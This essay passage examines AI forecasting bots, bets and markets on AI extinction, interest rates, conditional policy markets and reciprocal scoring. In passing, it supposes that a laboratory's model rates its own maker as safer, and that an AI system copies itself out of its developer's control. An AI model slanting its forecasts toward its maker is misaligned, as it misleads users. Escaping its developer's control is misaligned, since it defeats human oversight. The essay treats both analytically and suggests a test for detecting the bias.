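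Another way to combine a model's forecast with the market price is to put the price in the model's prompt. On 76 ForecastBench questions, adding the price improved the score of Bridgewater's system from 0.085 to 0.075, compared with 0.096 for the price alone. But this leaves a reader unable to tell what the model contributed. It is better to get the model's forecast first, with prediction-market sites blocked from its searches, and then combine it with the price using a fixed formula. Bridgewater blocked the largest of these sites when it tested its system without prices.

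### Forecasting AI, and the laboratory that made the model

Alexander points out that accurate AI forecasters would be especially useful for AI safety, because people in that field are already willing to act on forecasts. But he thinks AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, as the best human forecasters have. Both gave a 5% chance of a Millennium Prize Problem being solved in 2026. Results on general questions therefore aren't enough to show how far to trust AI forecasters on AI.

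Two things could lead language models in particular to underestimate AI. Their training data describe weaker systems than the ones they are forecasting, and a search only partly fixes that. Metaculus also reminds its bots, in its standard prompt, that good forecasters favour the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is good general advice, since 67% of the yes/no questions in the spring tournament resolved as no, but it is less suited to forecasting a benchmark score that doubles every few months.

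Bots have sometimes been more optimistic than professional forecasters. Metaculus describes a question about how well its own bots would rank in one of its quarterly contests. The professionals gave the outcome a 0.7% chance, the bots gave it 81%, and it happened. The professionals had noticed that two of the bots were in 277th and 299th place at the time. The bots had missed this and were optimistic about AI, so they were right partly because they knew less. One such question can distort a whole tournament, since it is worth 475 points on the head-to-head scale and would change the average over 99 questions by almost five.

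A linear extrapolation predicted AI's progress at forecasting fairly well, though it was slightly too cautious. FRI had projected that AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. In July, it announced that AI had probably reached parity. However, the announcement required only that the scores be statistically indistinguishable, which is easier than being equal.

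Another problem is that some forecasts are about the laboratories that make the models. The spring tournament asked whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March, and most of the leading bots used OpenAI's models. A laboratory could train a model to give reassuring answers about its products, or do so by accident while teaching it to be polite about the company. Many bots that appear independent would then share a bias in the laboratory's favor.

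An employee's forecast may be biased too, but the employee might know something that outsiders don't. The public version of a laboratory's model usually lacks inside information. For example, Claude forecast a 0.05% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis at about the time Anthropic announced one.

Readers can look for favouritism without waiting for any questions to resolve. Suppose they give two laboratories' models the same articles and ask about the chance of a serious safety incident at each company:

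| Model | Incident at OpenAI | Incident at Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's | 6% | 10% |
| Anthropic's | 10% | 6% |

Each model rates its own maker as safer. Both have the same evidence, so at least one is probably biased. Repeating the test with the companies' names swapped in the articles would show which model changes its answer. Averaging the two models' forecasts would give 8% for both companies and cancel the favouritism in this example.

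Averaging the forecasts of different laboratories' models wouldn't help if every model underestimated the risks of AI in general. Human forecasters who don't consult a model could provide a check, but they may become hard to find. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved forecasting accuracy by 24–28%, so anyone competing on accuracy has a good reason to use one.

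## Extinction, distant dates and policy choices

Metaculus could identify its best bots because it had hundreds of resolved questions to test them on. Some of the most important AI questions can't be used for such tests. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. A bet about 2040 ties up money for 14 years. If a government rejects a policy, no one will observe what the policy would have done.

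### Who would collect?

Suppose an exchange sells a contract that pays $1 if AI kills everyone by 2040. The buyer could never spend the dollar, so the contract is worth nothing to anyone, whatever they believe about AI. The opposite contract, which pays $1 if humanity survives, should cost the same as a government bond that pays $1 in 2040, because the bond is also worth something only if people are alive to spend the money. This is true whether investors put the chance of extinction at 1% or at 50%, so comparing the two prices wouldn't show how likely they think extinction is. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) derives the general rule that when two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors expect in futures where money still has value.

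If an extinction contract did trade at 2 cents, the price would come from people betting for fun or traders hoping to resell at 3 cents. Scoring rules also fail, because forecasters will see their scores only if extinction doesn't happen. A panelist who believes the chance of extinction is 10% therefore gets the best Brier score by saying 0%.

### Paying the pessimist first

In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will destroy humanity, found a way to bet on human extinction. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky pays back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface.

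In effect, Yudkowsky borrowed $100 for 13 years at 5.5% a year above inflation, and he owes nothing if the world ends. Let *p* be his probability of that and *d* the rate at which he discounts later payments. The bet is attractive to him if

100 > 200(1 − *p*)/(1 + *d*)¹³.

Without discounting, the bet is worth taking for Yudkowsky only if he puts the chance of extinction above 50%. The threshold falls to 35% at a discount rate of 2%, and to 17% at 4%. At 5.5%, the loan would suit even someone who thought AI harmless. Yudkowsky may also have had other reasons to accept, since the terms describe him as "trying to exploit Bryan's amazing bet-winning abilities" to keep the world from ending.

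The bet reveals even less about Caplan's beliefs. He had to compare $200 in 2030 with what $100 would earn elsewhere by then, and both are useless to him if the world ends. Caplan calls it primarily a bet that real interest rates (rates after inflation) stay below 5.5%. He would have accepted the same terms for the end of the world from any cause.

Prepaid bets are also hard to turn into a market because the optimist has to trust the pessimist to have the money years later. Setting the repayment aside in a locked account would remove that risk, but a pessimist who locks up $200 to receive $100 has $100 less to spend before the predicted extinction. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan says nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him until Greg Colbourn did.

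*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us all by the end of 2027* describes another, larger bet that Colbourn made. He thought AGI was at most five years away and would bring a roughly 90% chance of doom. His opponent put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million. When two people disagree that much, a huge range of terms suits them both, so the terms they choose are a poor guide to either person's probability.

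### Reading interest rates

People who expect the world to end can act on that belief without finding anyone to bet with, by saving less and borrowing more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if enough investors did so, real interest rates would rise. Rates would also rise if investors expected AI to make them rich, since people who will have plenty later have less reason to save now. In the standard model, the real interest rate is roughly

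*r* = ρ + δ + θ*g*.

Here ρ measures impatience, δ is the annual chance of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. An extinction risk of 1% a year adds about one percentage point to the interest rate. If θ is 2, half a percentage point of extra growth has the same effect. A rise in interest rates therefore can't show whether investors have become more hopeful or more afraid.

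Chow and colleagues found that in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, high real yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years, though they caution that the data points aren't independent. In an earlier post, they noted that real rates for loans of 30 to 50 years were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Someone who doubts the market's judgment of AI will choose the second explanation.

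The theory itself is also disputed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if AI is going to bring treatments that nobody can buy today, people might save for them instead of spending now. Maresca (2025) finds in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* that if the richest households will control most of the AI labour, competition for wealth beforehand can push rates up, even if nobody fears extinction.

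Andrews and Farboodi examined bond yields around 30 model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their date for AGI earlier. News of faster AI progress went with lower yields, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues would predict.

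Under the standard model, the bond market's reaction to the average AI release implies that investors lowered either their forecast of growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. The second reading is hard to believe because, if the changes were permanent, 30 releases would have removed 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with an annual chance of at least 2.9%. Yields could also have moved without either change in beliefs. AI may enrich people who save a lot, or it may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, as *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) also finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. Investors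 seem to react to AI news, but nobody can yet convert the reaction into a probability.

A single modeler can give a probability of extinction without any of these complications, but only because nothing happens to a modeler who is wrong. Such numbers can depend heavily on how someone asks for them. A reader of FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that when FRI asked the public about extinction in odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages, the estimates were about a million times lower. An FRI employee thought experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible, but nobody had tested this. In FRI's tournament, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Short-run accuracy couldn't settle that disagreement, because it had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks.

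### A contract that pays in 2040

People who win bets on a milestone such as AGI can collect, but they may have to wait a long time. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the milestone happens by the end of 2040, 14 years away. The exchange pays no interest on the money it holds, and traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar invested today would grow to $1.73 by then (1.04¹⁴), so a dollar paid in 2040 is worth 57.7 cents now.

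A trader who believes the chance is 10% values a "yes" contract at 10% of 57.7 cents, or 5.8 cents, and a "no" contract at 90% of 57.7 cents, or 52 cents. Since "yes" and "no" together cost a dollar, buying "no" is worthwhile only when "yes" costs more than 48 cents. When "yes" costs between 6 and 48 cents, the trader does better by staying out. Even someone certain that the milestone won't happen can't profit from betting against it unless "yes" costs more than 42 cents.

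Paying interest narrows this range. Suppose the exchange invests the dollar that each pair of traders deposits and pays the winner the proceeds:

| Interest paid | Trader buys "yes" below | Trader buys "no" when "yes" is above | Disagreement needed for a trade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5.8 cents | 48.0 cents | 73 points |
| 2% | 7.6 cents | 31.4 cents | 31 points |
| 3% | 8.7 cents | 21.4 cents | 14 points |
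| 4% | 10.0 cents | 10.0 cents | none |

The last column shows how far apart two traders' probabilities must be before both expect to gain from betting against each other. Without interest, a trader who puts the probability at 10% could trade only with one who puts it above 83%. On a one-year contract, a gap of 4 percentage points would be enough, so the large gap is almost entirely due to the long wait for payment. Fees and the wide spreads on unlikely outcomes increase the gap needed.

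Traders don't have to hold a contract until 2040. Someone who buys "no" can sell at a profit in two years if other traders have become more sceptical by then. But that is a bet on what other traders will think, which may have little to do with what happens by 2040.

Earning interest on their stakes also can't keep people attentive for 14 years. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, describe fading attention as a separate obstacle, which play money doesn't remove either. One proposal is to settle a long-term contract early, using the price from a second, experts-only market. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams object that this requires knowing who the experts are, and finding them was one of the reasons for having a market.

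A modeler has an advantage over bettors in forecasting distant dates. The AI Futures Model gives dates for the 2030s and beyond without tying up anyone's money, and the same simulations predict things that people can observe much sooner. Those earlier predictions allowed METR's report on Anthropic to reveal an error in the model within three months. A market price for 2040 comes with no such intermediate predictions. But near-term results can't test the later step that Tadepalli questions, so that part of the model's forecast is as hard to correct as a forecast of extinction.

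### When a conditional price misleads

To forecast the effect of a policy, an exchange can sell contracts that count only if the government adopts it. If the government doesn't, the exchange cancels the trades and returns the money. A second set of contracts counts only if the government rejects the policy. The difference between the two prices isn't necessarily the policy's effect, because the government's reasons for adopting a policy can also affect the prices.

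Suppose a proposed safety law would halve the risk of a serious AI accident. Legislators are waiting for the results of tests on new models, and they are much more likely to pass the law if the results are alarming:

| Test results | Chance of these results | Chance that the law passes | Accident risk with the law | Accident risk without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarming | 20% | 80% | 10% | 20% |
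| Reassuring | 80% | 10% | 1% | 2% |

Out of 100 such cases, the law passes in 24, of which 16 follow alarming results and 8 follow reassuring ones. The average accident risk in those cases is (16 × 10% + 8 × 1%)/24, or 7.0%. In the other 76 it is (4 × 20% + 72 × 2%)/76, or 2.9%. Bettors who know these figures should price an accident at 7.0 cents if the law passes and 2.9 cents if it doesn't. Passing the law in every case rather than in none would cut the risk from 5.6% to 2.8%, but these prices make it look as if the law more than doubles the risk.

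In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) give a similar example from the pandemic. A forecaster convinced that mask mandates save lives might still predict more deaths if the government imposes one, because a mandate is most likely when many people are dying.

Separate contracts for each test result would solve the problem in the table, since the law halves the risk in both rows. But legislators may respond to ten such factors, and even if each is a yes/no factor, there are 1,024 combinations, far too many for bettors. Alexander suggests that language models could work through them, though this helps only if someone thinks of the factors that matter. A lottery would work without listing any factors. If the government occasionally decided at random whether to pass the law, and bets counted only in those cases, its passage would not depend on the test results. A legislature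 seems unlikely to agree to that.

A modeler can hold the test results fixed and change only the law, much as Lifland changed only Anthropic's training schedule. This gives policymakers an estimate of the law's effect, which the conditional price doesn't. The estimate may be wrong, and it is hard to check because nobody will see what happens both with and without the law.

Alexander says FRI is looking for a way to test this skill in the strategy game *Freeciv*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, then compare the actual effect with a forecast. About a year earlier, FRI had found AI forecasters significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Failure at *Freeciv* would be a good reason to doubt a forecaster's judgment about AI regulation, though success wouldn't prove that it understands the subject.

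### Scoring forecasters against each other

Karger and colleagues propose a method called reciprocal scoring for questions with no available outcome to score forecasts against. An organizer recruits people with good forecasting records and splits them into teams that can't communicate with each other. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the organizer pays more for closer predictions. If everyone expects the other team to look for the truth, each person's best prediction of that team's median is their own best estimate of the truth.

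The method's weakness is that any answer can win if everyone expects it. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all do careful research and say 500 million, but they would also win if they all said zero. If two of them know that the third will do the research regardless, they have to do it too. The method therefore depends on recruiting people whom the others trust to be conscientious.

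It also discourages people from using information that the other team may lack. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding some obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. With 12 people, it is 28%. An employee of an AI laboratory would often have to ignore their most valuable knowledge, because outsiders couldn't find it.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people in June 2021, using ten questions on topics such as COVID cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of the month. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. On a standardized measure of error, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the control group. The first two scores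 were statistically indistinguishable. On a measure that used people's full range of forecasts, the matching group did slightly but significantly worse than the accuracy group.

The study is good evidence that prizes for matching superforecasters' forecasts can make people try harder. It is weaker evidence about forecasts of extinction, because the superforecasters in the study could win a prize for accuracy, and no one forecasting extinction would have that incentive.

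A second test used policy forecasts that nobody could score. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change American COVID deaths. The teams had no contact, but their rankings had a correlation of 0.83. Both ranked a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order near the top, and their pooled estimate was over 40,000 lives saved that year.

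But agreement didn't make them right about the pandemic itself. Their median forecast for deaths in 2020 without new policies was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. Later research supported some of their rankings, such as ranking strict mask rules above school closures, and gave less support to stay-at-home orders. Seven of the 19 who answered a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something that differed from their exact belief, by 15% on average.

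Such differences could be much larger on AI risk. A forecaster who privately believes 20% but expects the other team to say 3% earns most by saying 3%. If everyone reasons this way, the method measures what people think is respectable to say. In FRI's 2022 tournament, participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. They may have had better judgment in general, or they may have found the consensus easy to predict because their own views were close to it. Without an outcome, the data can't show which explanation is right.

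In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still think the method is worth using. They argue that because so many lives are at stake, even modest gains in information that help only with planning one to five years ahead would be very valuable.

### Markets that settle themselves

A market can apply the same idea by paying traders according to its own final price instead of the outcome. In the simplest version, the market closes at a secret time. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams think traders will mostly take the question at face value, because they have nothing else in common to coordinate on. They tried it with six people, too few for statistical conclusions, and found that trading could look much the same as in an ordinary market. In a follow-up experiment reported in *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020), the two kinds of market were practically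 equally accurate.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls a market that settles at its own final price a bubble with no fundamental value. It also discusses a market on scientific replications that organizers settled at final prices because the replications were taking too long. Traders in that market had expected it to settle on the replication results, so it isn't evidence that settling at final prices works. Manipulation is also more dangerous than in an ordinary market, because a manipulator with enough money to hold the price until the close can determine which bets win.

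Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a version that makes this harder. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and each give a probability once. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability. The last forecast, *f*, then serves as the answer. Someone who moved the forecast from *q*₀ to *q* receives a multiple of

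*f* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *f*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀)).

This is Hanson's rule with the final forecast, a probability, in place of the actual outcome. Suppose the multiple is $100 and someone raises the forecast from 10% to 20%. They earn $8.50 if the final forecast is 25% and lose $3.70 if it returns to 10%. The last few people get a flat fee because they would have too much influence over the final forecast.

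If all the later forecasters have information of their own, their forecasts should correct an early exaggeration before the end, so each forecaster does best by being honest as long as the others are honest. Forecasters earn nothing for simply repeating the previous forecast.

The proof assumes that everyone has the same prior beliefs and that each person's information is independent of the others', given the true answer. Neither assumption fits AI risk well, because people who disagree about extinction often disagree before they look at any evidence, and many forecasters rely on the same METR reports. Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments, which would show how much it matters when these assumptions fail.

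### A vote share is not a probability

Readers can easily misunderstand a question that will be resolved by other people's opinions, as FRI's panel shows. Its first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and can replace any software engineer. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), FRI asked respondents "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. FRI's report at first presented this as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen.

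Two experts could both answer 23% while believing very different things. One thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance and expects the whole panel to recognize it if it comes. The other is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of panelists to call it rapid. Readers can't tell from the number which expert is typical. Panelists also choose only the best match among three scenarios, so one could choose "rapid" in 2030 even if AI had done only part of what that scenario describes.

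FRI corrected the report after critics pointed this out. It made the mistake even though it specializes in questions of this kind and has studied reciprocal scoring. Anyone who uses a prediction of other people's answers as a probability has to show that those people will agree once the facts are known, and they may not agree about AI progress.

### Nearer events as stand-ins

The remaining option is to bet on a sooner event that people will survive and that bears on the risk of catastrophe. In Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world economy changes drastically by the end of 2044, for example if inflation-adjusted world output quadruples. Whichever man wins can expect to collect, but the bet measures how much AI changes the economy, not whether the change is good or bad. Caplan also decides whether Karnofsky has won.

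A stand-in event is useful only if it is much more likely when a catastrophe is coming than when one isn't. Suppose a reader gives AI catastrophe by 2050 a 5% chance, and thinks a deadly AI accident by 2035 has a 60% chance if a catastrophe is coming and a 40% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, an accident should raise their estimate to 7.3%, and the absence of one should lower it to 3.4%. They would therefore learn little about catastrophe from a perfect forecast of accidents.

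Inferring the chance of catastrophe from a price is even less reliable. If *c* is the chance of catastrophe, the chance of an accident is 0.4 + 0.2*c*. A price of 41 cents then implies a 5% chance of catastrophe, and a price of 43 cents implies 15%. That two-cent difference, which triples the estimate, is no larger than the normal gap between buying and selling prices on Polymarket.

Other events might provide stronger evidence. Suppose the chance that an AI system copies itself out of its developer's control by 2030 is 50% if a catastrophe is coming and 5% otherwise. If it happened, the 5% estimate of catastrophe would rise to 34%. But those two percentages are judgments too, and no bet can test them. An accident might also make catastrophe less likely by frightening governments into action. Bettors can forecast the event, but someone still has to model how it would change the risk of catastrophe.

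Events that optimists and pessimists forecast differently are also hard to find. In FRI's tournament, the people most and least worried about AI mostly agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, though they disagreed about extinction. If both sides make the same short-run forecasts, the outcomes won't show which side is right about extinction.
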